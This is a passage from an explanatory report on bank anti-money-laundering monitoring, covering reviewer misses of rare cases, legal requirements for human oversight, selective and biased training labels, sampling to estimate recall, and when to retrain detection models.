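where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.8. Both things therefore seem to have changed, although the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. The comparison is also imperfect because the laboratory differed from the clinic in more ways than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

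Security staff show a similar effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested officers on X-ray images of bags in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The officers found more weapons when weapons were common, and the improvement lasted into a later set in which weapons were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

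How often people miss a target depends on how rare its type is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an analyst who regularly finds structured cash deposits might still overlook the few customers involved in human trafficking.

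Reviewers may miss rare cases partly because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If the conclusion in its title applies to alert review, an analyst could miss a case through inattention without being overworked.

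How rarely an analyst sees a deserving case depends on the monitor's precision. In the invented bank's ordinary queue, precision is 6%, so the effect should be milder than in breast screening. It should be stronger in audits, because only 15 of the 5,000 alerts that the triage model closed deserved investigation. That is 0.3%, about the normal rate of cancer in screening mammograms. If the staff checking those alerts missed 30% of the deserving ones, they would have to check about 1,300, rather than 900, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Deserving cases would be even rarer in a random below-the-line sample.

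These figures are only a guide, because reading bank records differs from searching an image. An analyst can compare transactions with a customer's declared income, for example, while someone searching an image has to spot a faint shape. But people in both jobs could become reluctant to say "yes" after hundreds of innocent cases, and banks have no good reason to assume their staff are immune.

### Does requiring a human reviewer help?

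Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and uses evidence of this kind to argue that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Worse, the requirement can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes instead that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval.

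The usual reply to criticism of human oversight is that it fails when organisations do it badly. In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim accept that a human reviewer can create a false sense of security. They argue that organisations should first decide what the reviewer should achieve, then choose someone with the right expertise and enough authority. The ICO's conditions are similar and include training, independence and a manageable caseload.

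Such conditions are necessary, but the mammography experiment shows they are not enough. The radiologists had five to 30 years' experience and were doing their normal work, with full authority to call a patient back, and they still missed 30% of the test cancers. Extra time alone may not help much either. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several laboratory attempts that failed to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to wait before answering and filming them as they searched.

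A blind second review, in which another person judges the case without seeing the first decision, should help if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently missed 30% of deserving alerts, both would miss only 9%. In practice their mistakes overlap. Becker and colleagues report that a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect in one experiment but not in another. Reviewing every closure twice would also require the invented bank to nearly double its team of 28.

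Blind review of a sample is much cheaper and at least shows the bank where its analysts disagree. The mammography results suggest mixing escalated alerts into the sample, so that suspicious cases aren't rare and the second reviewer can't assume that the first analyst closed every alert.

Seeded test cases address rarity more directly. Becker and colleagues asked 102 undergraduates to search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without noticeably more false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for whichever kind appeared more often in the added trials. A bank that seeded only cash-structuring cases might therefore make its analysts better at finding structuring but not other suspicious activity.

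*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found no clear advantage for seeding over double review. One group of young volunteers searched simulated scans in pairs, with a third person settling disagreements. In the other arrangement, each scan had one initial reader, who also saw enough added targets to raise their frequency from 4% to 44%. The initial readers' workload was the same in both. Readers found more targets with seeding but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. A bank might still accept more false alarms in return for finding more targets, because an investigator checks each escalation and can stop those that are needless. But it might get the same result by telling analysts to escalate more readily.

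Seeding is more clearly useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If the invented bank added 100 disguised past cases with well-established outcomes to a month's alerts, the workload would rise by 1%. If analysts wrongly closed 30 of them, their miss rate on such cases would probably be between 22% and 40%. Raising the share of deserving alerts from 6% to 20% would take about 1,750 seeded cases a month and nearly five more analysts. Airports in many countries insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and retrain screeners who miss too many.

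The evidence for hiding the model's score is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI system when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. A bank could hide the score until the analyst has recorded a provisional disposition, then let the analyst revise it. Comparing the two decisions would show how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the score, and seeded cases would show whether those changes were usually right. But if analysts work from the highest score down, they can infer an alert's score from its place in the queue, so the bank would have to shuffle alerts within each band.

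Green is therefore right that adding a reviewer is no evidence that a system is safe, but review can still be useful. The radiologists found 70% of the test cancers, and the hypothetical bank's analysts would find 420 deserving customers among 10,000 alerts. The important measure is how many cases reviewers miss, which a bank can track. Requiring banks to do so would be close to Green's own demand for evidence that oversight works.

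### What the law counts as real review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. A warning and some training might satisfy that wording, which does not require anyone to show that overseers catch the system's mistakes.

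The Dutch Banking Association says that anti-money-laundering systems are not on the Act's high-risk list, and the text supports this. Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but it exempts AI used to detect financial fraud and has no entry for banks' monitoring of money laundering. A bank that reused its laundering scores to decide who gets a loan would have a weaker case that its system is not high-risk. The list does include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a welfare agency's fraud monitor could fall under Article 14 if it were used for such decisions.

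The more relevant text for banks is *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. It lets banks use automated processes and AI for decisions, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

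The article does not define "meaningful", but it says the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A person who approves every recommendation without examining the case could hardly do that. The ICO's guidance is a sensible practical standard, although it is British and does not determine how courts will read the EU regulation. Its optional suggestions include a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

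The decisions that Article 76 lists for human intervention do not include closing an alert or filing a report. The Dutch Banking Association says strict quality checks would be essential if models ever filed reports automatically. Article 76 mainly protects customers from wrongful decisions about their accounts, and a bank could fully comply with it without knowing how many suspicious customers its analysts wrongly clear.

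## How review decisions become training labels

An analyst who wrongly closes an alert creates a wrong label, because the bank trains its next model on the recorded decisions. If analysts at the hypothetical bank miss 30% of the customers they should escalate, 180 customers are wrongly labeled innocent in the training data. More careful review would reduce that number, but an escalated alert would still record a suspicion rather than a proven crime, and the 990,000 customers nobody reviewed would still have no labels.

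### What a filed report records

Two reports to the authorities can rest on very different evidence and still give a model the same label. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, studied 148 claims that Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, refused to pay and reported as suspected money laundering. One was for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000. Somebody had tampered with its engraved chassis number, and the number in its electronics matched a car on an international stolen-vehicle alert. Another was for a television worth about $2,000. The insurer first suspected that the order confirmation was forged, but the shop confirmed the sale. The buyer turned out to be a company linked to the customer. The customer could not show that the company's accounts recorded the transfer, so the insurer filed a report.

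In February 2026, Goldar and colleagues searched a public database of Norwegian court decisions and found no prosecution of a Fremtind customer for money laundering. Many offences never reach a court, so the suspicions could still be right, but the labels are based on the insurer's own conclusions.

Defensive reports involve even less suspicion than the television case. Goldar and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the UK's Law Commission, which found that firms without clear feedback tend to file such reports. Suppose the invented bank files defensively on 2% of the 9,400 innocent customers among its alerts. That adds 188 false positives to the 420 customers its analysts correctly report, so 31% of its positive labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels would partly learn to predict which customers the bank reports defensively.

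A bank could use a stricter label, such as whether it closed the customer's account. The Dutch Banking Association warns that moving from escalations to reports to closed accounts as the label does not necessarily improve accuracy. For example, a bank may close an account because the customer is expensive to monitor, which has little to do with whether the customer laundered money.

Recording details beyond a yes or no would probably help more. If investigators note the type of laundering they suspect, the bank can check whether its labels cover each type or come almost entirely from one. It could also record the strength of the evidence and give reports with weak evidence less influence in training. A bank can find out how much wrong labels matter by testing its methods on simulated data where the correct labels are known. In *AMLGENTEX*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) built a simulator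 for this purpose with staff from the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank. It lets users add label errors deliberately.

### How often the authorities report back

Feedback from the authorities could correct some of these labels, but banks get little of it. US banks and other financial firms filed more than 2.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2019. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or what the reports contribute to a case. FinCEN, which receives the reports, therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback.

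Congress had tried to fix this with a law that took effect in January 2021, which required the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics, including how often banks' reports contributed to arrests and convictions. For its first report, the department asked agencies for these statistics, but none supplied them. Without such records, officials cannot work out what share of reports were useful, let alone tell each bank which of its reports were.

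The closest available figures are counts of investigations, not reports. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency told GAO that 13% of its investigations in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 began with information from financial firms' reports. The Secret Service used such reports in 313 investigations in 2020 and 275 in 2021. These numbers are good evidence that reporting helps the police, but a bank can't turn them into labels because they don't show how many reports were of no use to investigators.

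Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. Justice Department officials told GAO that one investigation may involve reading more than 100 reports, of which only some are useful. Agencies have no agreed definition of "using" a report. The law keeps reports confidential, so prosecutors rarely cite them in court filings, and court records don't show which ones mattered.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that feedback to individual institutions was irregular and involved relatively few of them. There has been some progress since then. After the 2022 audit, the Justice Department surveyed what its agencies could record, and GAO notes that the department's second report contained more statistics. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, updated in March 2026, FinCEN's fiscal 2026 budget request still listed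 creating the office meant to handle more of this contact with individual banks.

The feedback that does arrive mostly concerns successes. For example, FinCEN gives yearly awards for investigations that used financial firms' reports, and writes to the firms whose reports contributed to the nominated cases. A bank can use such a letter as an unusually reliable positive label, but it can't infer anything about its reports from not receiving one, and treating silence as a negative label would ruin its training data. The confirmed cases may be more useful as disguised tests for analysts than as training data, because the tests need only a few cases with well-established outcomes.

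### Decisions that arrive late

Even if a bank accepts its own decisions as labels, it has to wait for them, usually longest for the positive ones. Suppose a bank closes innocent alerts within a week but takes 60 days to decide on those it eventually reports. If it trains a model in mid-July on every June alert with a recorded decision, the data will contain thousands of closures and almost no reports. The model would then treat any pattern that first appeared in June as safe.

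The bank can avoid this by leaving all alerts less than about 60 days old out of the training data, including those it has already closed. The drawback is that the model isn't trained on anything from the latest two months. Treating open alerts as false alarms would be worse, because the alerts that stay open longest are often the most suspicious.

Card-fraud researchers found a way to use investigators' early decisions without waiting for the remaining labels. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues trained one classifier on the few transactions that investigators check promptly and another on the great majority, whose labels arrive later, for instance when customers dispute a payment. They then combined the two scores. In tests on more than 75 million transactions over three years, this produced more precise alerts than pooling the data. Investigators'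 decisions are too few to have much influence in a pooled dataset, even though they concern the kind of transaction that the model has to rank.

A money-laundering team could copy the separation but would not get the late labels, because its customers don't dispute payments. Most customers who trigger no alert are never labeled.

### Customers nobody reviewed

Selective labels cause trouble because the customers with labels differ from those without. Let x be the facts that the bank records about a customer. Let y be 1 if the customer deserves investigation and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if somebody reviewed the customer. The bank learns y, at best, only when r = 1, so a model trained on reviewed customers estimates

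P(y = 1 | x, r = 1),

while the bank wants P(y = 1 | x) for everyone. These are equal if, among customers with the same recorded facts, the chance of a review does not depend on whether they deserve one. The bank also needs some reviewed customers for every combination of facts, or the model has to guess.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never finds out whether that defendant would have missed the trial. Judges also notice things in the courtroom that no dataset contains, so a released defendant and a jailed one may differ even if their records look identical.

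Unrecorded facts matter less in a bank than in a court, because the bank's monitor raises alerts from the same data that a new model would use. But the bank has a more serious shortage of reviewed cases to compare. A judge may release one of two similar defendants and detain the other, while a bank with a fixed threshold never reviews anyone below it unless a case arrives by another route.

That difference also limits contraction, the remedy that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model then picks the riskiest of them to detain until the detention rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the model's results with that judge's. A bank could do something similar only if it had used a lower threshold, and so reviewed more customers, in some branches or years.

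The simplest way to fill the gap is to label every unalerted customer as innocent. At the invented bank, this mislabels 400 of the 1,000 customers who deserve investigation, though they make up only 0.04% of those labelled innocent. Analysts wrongly cleared another 180, so 580 of the 1,000 would carry the wrong label.

How much this harms the model depends on which customers the bank missed. Leaving aside innocent customers whom the bank reports by mistake, the model learns

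P(label = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(the bank finds the case | y = 1, x).

If the bank found 60% of cases of every kind, all the scores would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking of customers would not change. In practice, a monitor finds some schemes much more easily than others. Suppose every customer of the invented bank who deserves investigation uses one of two schemes, and one in ten of the customers who show either scheme's pattern deserves investigation. For simplicity, suppose also that analysts judge every alert correctly.

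| Pattern | Customers showing it | Deserve investigation | Of these, alerted | True rate | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash just under the limit | 6,000 | 600 | 540 | 10% | 9% |
| Many small transfers | 4,000 | 400 | 60 | 10% | 1.5% |

The two patterns are equally suspicious, but the model would rate the cash pattern six times as risky, and repeated retraining could widen the gap.

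A real bank can't see how many criminal payments its labels miss, because it doesn't know the true rates. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated about 1.56 million payments, 2,995 of them criminal. A criminal payment received a confirmed label only if a simulated set of rules flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of criminal payments received this label, and those that used evasive tactics received it at about half the rate of the others. Every payment the rules didn't flag was recorded as legitimate.

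One fairly simple model in the simulation found 91% of the 44 confirmed criminal payments in the test period with 200 alerts a day. That percentage is based on a small number of payments and excludes criminal payments that the rules or the investigator had missed. The 14.5% figure results from the simulation's design, so it is not an estimate of how much real banks miss.

### Closed alerts and ordinary customers

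A bank can take its examples of innocent customers from two very different groups: customers who triggered an alert that an analyst then closed, and ordinary customers who never triggered one. Leaving out the first group may seem cleaner, because closed alerts are ambiguous. The model would then be trained to tell reported customers from ordinary ones.

Leaving closed alerts out of the training data can badly mislead the model. Suppose all the invented bank's 10,000 alerts concern large cash deposits, no other customers make such deposits, and analysts report exactly the 600 customers who should be reported. Without the 9,400 closed alerts, every customer in the training data who deposited a lot of cash is a positive example. The model would learn that large cash deposits are almost proof of laundering, when the true rate is 6%. It would reproduce the old rule and learn nothing from the analysts'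 work.

A model trained only on alerts, without ordinary customers, may become good at identifying which large cash deposits are innocent, which is all a triage model needs. But if the bank then uses it to score all one million customers, it will be scoring people unlike any in its training data.

In *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues studied which transactions to use for training, with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained a model on reported cases, alerts that the bank had investigated but not reported, and normal transactions that nobody had investigated. Omitting either the unreported alerts or the normal transactions could make the model worse. But the model predicted whether the bank would report a transaction, so a better score meant closer agreement with the bank's past decisions.

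Training data can include ordinary customers, labeled innocent, without adding many wrong labels. A random 10,000 of the invented bank's unalerted customers would contain about four who deserve investigation. But the training data would still have no correctly labeled examples of the schemes that the monitor misses. To get those examples, somebody has to review customers below the alert threshold.

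### What a random sample can find

If the invented bank investigated a random 5,000 of its 990,000 unalerted customers, it could expect to find about two who deserve investigation. At 360 reviews per analyst, this would take 14 analysts, half the bank's team, a full month.

If the bank finds exactly two, its best estimate is that it missed 396 customers, close to the true 400. But a count as small as two could easily have come from a much lower or higher total. The 95% range runs from about 48 missed customers to about 1,430, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. The bank also has a 13% chance of finding nobody, in which case its best estimate would be that it missed no one.

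Repeating the sample every month improves the estimate slowly. After a year, the bank would have reviewed 60,000 customers and could expect to find 24 missed cases. If the number of missed cases had stayed stable, the range for recall would narrow to between 50% and 70%. That would be precise enough to notice a serious decline, but the bank would have done 50% more reviewing all year.

Those ranges account only for sampling error and assume the analysts make no mistakes. When cases that deserve escalation are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false finds than real ones. If analysts wrongly escalate one in 1,000 of the innocent customers in a single sample, they add about five false finds to the two real ones. The bank would then estimate that it had missed 1,386 customers and that its recall was 30%, half the true figure.

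Reviewers find so few cases that the bank can have a second person investigate each one from scratch. Overlooked cases are harder to correct, because checking for them means repeating thousands of reviews. Reviewers are also more likely to overlook cases in the shortened reviews that banks often use for sampled customers.

### Sampling just under the threshold

Suppose half of the 400 missed customers are among the 20,000 with the highest scores below the threshold. A sample of 5,000 from that group would contain about 50 of them, compared with two in a sample of everyone. Reviewing the sample would give the bank useful training examples and a good idea of whether its threshold is too high.

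It gives a poor estimate of recall. A bank that looked only at this group would correctly estimate that the group contains 200 missed customers. But if the bank assumed that nobody further down deserved investigation, it would put its recall at 75%, when the true figure is 60%.

Extrapolation is meant to fill that gap. The bank plots how the share of deserving customers falls as scores fall, then extends the curve to customers it did not sample. This can work for customers who use a familiar scheme on a smaller scale, since their scores should decline gradually. But customers whose scheme the model doesn't recognise may score as low as pensioners and students, so the bank can't expect a trend near the threshold to reveal them.

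The bank can do better by dividing its 5,000 reviews between the two groups.

| Group | Customers | Reviewed | Expected finds | Customers that each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 20,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 8 |
| Everyone else without an alert | 970,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 388 |

This design provides 25 new examples for training and still gives everyone some chance of a review, but the larger group remains a source of uncertainty. There is a 60% chance of finding no missed customers in that group, in which case the bank would estimate about 200 missed customers overall and recall of 75%. Finding one would change those estimates to 588 and 51%.

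### Counting each case by its chance of selection

The last column of the table is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which corrects for the fact that some customers were likelier to be reviewed than others. If πᵢ is the probability that the bank reviews customer i, the estimated number of deserving customers is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

added up over everyone reviewed. Customers with alerts count once, because the bank reviews them all. In the simple random sample of 5,000, every customer had one chance in 198 of being reviewed, so each counts 198 times. With 600 finds among the alerts and two in the sample, the estimate is 600 + 2 × 198 = 996, very close to the true 1,000.

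The bank can use the same weights in training by multiplying the model's error on each customer by 1/πᵢ. On average, this makes the training data resemble the whole customer base. If the sample's labels are right, this is much better than labeling every unalerted customer innocent.

However, two people now account for 40% of the total weight of the positive examples. If both happen to run car washes, the model may learn that car washes are suspicious. The 602 positive examples are worth about as much as 13 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. One wrong label in the sample also does as much damage as 198 wrong labels among the alerts.

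A common compromise is to cap the weights. With a cap of 20, the two customers would count for 40 instead of 396, so their peculiarities would affect the model less, but training would again give too little weight to the kinds of case that the monitor misses. The bank should still use the uncapped weights to estimate recall.

Weighting can't help with customers who had no chance of selection, because their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. A bank should therefore record how it chose each reviewed case and with what probability. Without that record, it cannot later tell a random pick from a case an analyst pulled because it looked odd.

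### Choosing cases the model can learn from

A random sample is good for measurement but wasteful for training, since nearly all the customers in it are obviously innocent. Active learning uses the model to choose which cases people label next. It usually selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, because their labels should change the model most.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected items from real traffic for people to review for its content moderation model. Some were chosen at random, some because they scored above a threshold, and some because the model was least sure about them. The mixture matters because choosing only uncertain items would miss cases where the model is confident but wrong.

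The same mixture would suit a bank, although each label takes much more work. A moderator can often judge a short text on its own, while an analyst may need 20 minutes just for a first check of an alert. The random audits that justify closing alerts automatically can also supply the random part of the labels. But when the bank estimates recall, it must either keep random and chosen cases separate or weight each case according to its known chance of selection.

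A bank has no labels for a scheme that was absent from its model's training data. The Dutch Banking Association suggests looking for unusual behaviour, trying different features from time to time and having analysts review the results. Once the bank has built a model for a suspected new scheme, analysts can investigate a sample of the customers it flags to check whether it is detecting the intended behaviour. The association admits that most unusual behaviour is innocent, so getting labels this way is also expensive.

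### Borrowing labels from a related offence

Labels may be easier to get from another team's cases. Fremtind had only 148 reported laundering claims from 2020 to 2025, but it also had 1,582 claims that its investigators concluded were fraudulent and 1,800 that they found suspicious but without enough evidence for the police. Goldar and colleagues tested whether these other claims could help a model find laundering.

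The researchers trained one version of the model with only the laundering claims as positive examples, and another with all the investigated claims as positive examples, without distinguishing laundering from fraud. Both versions used the same 66 facts available when a customer registers a claim, such as the customer's insurance products, past claims and premium payments. The researchers always trained on earlier claims and tested on later ones.

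They measured performance with a capture rate, the share of laundering claims that appear near the top of the model's ranking:

0.25 × (share found in the top 2%) + 0.50 × (share in the top 4%) + 0.25 × (share in the top 6%).

The insurer considers it realistic to review 2–6% of claims. Ranking the claims at random would give a capture rate of 4%. The model trained on laundering alone had an average capture rate of 53.2%, and adding the fraud cases raised this to 64.8%. A third version, which learned laundering, fraud and unproven fraud as separate categories, reached 57.8%.

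The results for the four test periods show when the extra labels were most useful.

| Test period | Laundering claims available for training | Capture rate, laundering labels only | Capture rate, all investigated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 48.3% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 90 | 52.4% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 119 | 65.7% | 66.8% |

By the last period, the advantage had almost disappeared. Each period had only 29 laundering claims, so a single claim changes the share found by more than three percentage points, and the exact pattern is uncertain. Still, borrowed labels plausibly help most when a firm has few of its own. A bank facing a new type of laundering might start with its fraud team's cases, then rely more on laundering cases as they accumulate. This should work only where the two offences leave similar traces.

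The labels Goldar and colleagues used also reflected how the insurer worked. The number of investigations rose and fell over the years, which they think could partly reflect staffing, regulatory pressure or changes in what investigators were looking for. A model could have learned to recognise busy periods instead of suspicious claims. They therefore used fewer legitimate claims from periods with few investigations, so that a claim's date would be less useful for predicting its label. Banks that have changed their alert rules or hired many analysts in a short time have reason to do the same.

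Borrowing did not solve the problem of selective labels. The insurer settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation, and the study included only laundering claims that its staff had already caught. The best model therefore captured nearly two-thirds of known cases. A model would have received no credit for ranking an undiscovered laundering claim first, because the data recorded that claim as legitimate.

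## When and how the monitoring model is retrained

After choosing its labels, a bank has to decide when to retrain the model on them and how to check the new model before relying on it. A model that is retrained too rarely reflects old behaviour, but a bank that retrains too readily may replace a working model with one trained on a faulty data feed or a few unusual months.

### Refresh, retraining and redevelopment

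The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes three kinds of model maintenance. A periodic refresh fits the same model design to the newest data on a fixed date. The association gives the example of refreshing a triage model once a year, even if performance hasn't slipped. Triggered retraining involves the same work, but an event such as a fall in precision starts it. Redevelopment changes the design, for instance by adding features or new data sources.

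Retraining can't fix a model that lacks the right inputs. Suppose a bank's model has a dozen features about cash and none that counts small incoming transfers. Retraining on newer data only changes how much each cash feature matters, so customers who launder money through small transfers will still look ordinary. The bank has to build the missing feature and find some labelled cases to train on. A bank that runs a separate model for each risk can rebuild one without changing the others, although separate models are worse at recognising combinations of risks.

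The association calls fully automating a periodic refresh "rarely practical" because many of the labels aren't available yet when the refresh is due, and because automated retraining can't guarantee that the new model still covers every risk. For example, if the invented bank's 600 deserving alerts include ten trafficking cases, a retrained model might find 630 deserving customers but miss all ten, and a program that compared only the totals would still release it.

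The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises British police forces to set limits for when a tool needs attention. A breach should lead to human review, retesting and retraining, and send the tool back to the force's ethics committee. Forces should also retrain and retest at regular intervals, even if no limit has been breached.

### What the stability index can and cannot detect

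The Population Stability Index is the usual trigger for reviewing a model. To calculate it, a bank divides customers into bands. For example, it might use three bands based on how much cash customers deposit each month. The index is the sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share). The expected shares often come from the training data.

| Cash paid in | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
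|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| A little | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lot | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The ten-point rise counts for more than the ten-point fall because it starts from a smaller share.

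Credit scorers conventionally treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift. The bank would do nothing here under that convention, even though the share of customers depositing a lot of cash has risen by half. The association sensibly wants banks to set limits that suit their own data and the model's sensitivity to each feature.

A bank can also calculate the index on the model's scores, but it is a poor measure of changes among the few customers with the highest scores. If the number of alerts doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 among a million customers, an index with one band above the threshold and one below it would be only 0.007, and analysts would notice the extra alerts long before the index showed a marked change.

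Concept drift is even harder to detect because the formula uses only inputs, not outcomes. In the earlier example, if all 400 customers who took up a new laundering method had moved from one half of an evenly split feature to the other, the index would have been less than one-millionth. If they had started laundering money through payments that looked the same as before, it would have been exactly zero.

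Another common mistake is to retrain a model because its input data has shifted, without checking whether its performance has worsened. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 online payments from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between the first and second halves, but a fraud model's performance did not consistently get worse. With so many payments, a statistical test will detect shifts too small to matter, and some large shifts may be in features the model hardly uses.

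Monitoring the error rate instead of the inputs didn't help on these data. Dasari tried ADWIN, a detector that compares a model's earlier and more recent error rates. Because fraud was rare, the error rate fluctuated, and in 51 of 54 configurations ADWIN used up all its permitted retrains on false alarms.

The association therefore treats a breached limit as an "investigative trigger", so someone has to find out why the figures moved. If a software upgrade has started recording cash deposits as transfers, the bank should repair the feed, since a model retrained on those records would learn the error. If the change is seasonal, as in December, waiting may be enough. A lasting change in how customers pay is a good reason for a refresh. Precision may also fall for reasons unrelated to customers, for instance if newly hired analysts escalate fewer alerts.

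### Fixed dates or triggers

Dasari's main experiment used 3,933 simulated runs to compare retraining at regular intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passed a limit, and retraining when ADWIN detected a change. Each method was allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and each new model took effect after a delay. In the synthetic data, the relation between inputs and correct answers changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases. The table shows accuracy after that change for models that stayed fixed between retrains, as a validated bank model normally would.

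| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The plain schedule did best after sudden and gradual changes, even though the other two methods are meant for those changes. It did worse when the pattern went back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error limit failed because random fluctuations kept triggering it. At the shortest delay, it used up every permitted retrain before the real change arrived. With a longer delay, its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, simply because it couldn't start a new retrain while another was under way. ADWIN, by contrast, seldom reacted to gradual change.

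These results somewhat overstate the advantage of scheduled retraining. Each false alarm used up one of a limited number of retrains, whereas a bank that investigated each alarm before retraining would have kept most of its allowance. The experiment is good evidence against retraining automatically after every alarm, but weaker evidence against using alarms at all.

It also shows that a slow release process can disrupt a retraining schedule. Retrains were planned every 500 steps, but each model took 520 steps to train and deploy, so every second retrain was skipped. Likewise, a bank that plans a refresh each quarter but takes four months to approve one will complete two a year.

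In a second set of runs, the model also made a small adjustment after every case, and no retraining method beat never retraining by a meaningful margin in any of the 54 comparisons. Full retraining at regular intervals seemed to do slight harm on loan data from LendingClub, where accuracy was 70.2% with it and 71.5% without it. Dasari attributes this to each retrain using a small batch of recent cases and discarding what the model had learned from older ones. The harm could be greater at a bank, because a year of recent alerts may contain hardly any examples of a rare scheme. The bank should probably keep old, well-established cases of rare schemes in its training data.

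Banks can't easily copy Dasari's continuous adjustment, which used only a simple linear model and assumed that the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction. A money-laundering monitor adjusted after every decision on an alert would learn from quickly closed alerts first and from those that led to reports much later, and nobody would have validated the version in use.

The cost of retraining matters as well. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a sum to minimise:

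α × (number of retrains) + (error rates added up over all periods),

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of all the errors a model would make in one period if every prediction were wrong. They prove that the best schedule over T periods never contains more than

T − √(α / L)

retrains, where L is the most that one extra period of newer training data can change the error rate.

Suppose a bank plans for 12 months, one more month of data changes the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points (L = 0.001), and α is 0.036. The limit is then six retrains. If retraining cost four times as much, the limit would be zero and the bank should not retrain the model that year. The limit can be well above the best number of retrains. In the first case, the cheapest schedule would retrain only once, around the middle of the year, even if every month of newer data lowered the error rate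 by the full 0.1 percentage points.

Regol and colleagues also observe that methods that retrain whenever the data shift do so "far too often" when retraining is expensive. Their own method forecasts how old and new models will perform, and they report that it beat existing methods on seven datasets. A bank would struggle to use the formula precisely. It can estimate how much staff time retraining takes, but it would also have to put a price on missing a launderer and know how many it misses.

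A system could instead learn from experience when to retrain. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested one on flight-delay data. At each step, the system chose whether to update the model or wait, and it updated about nine times, or in 1.6% of steps. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.207, compared with 0.172 under a schedule that updated six times as often.

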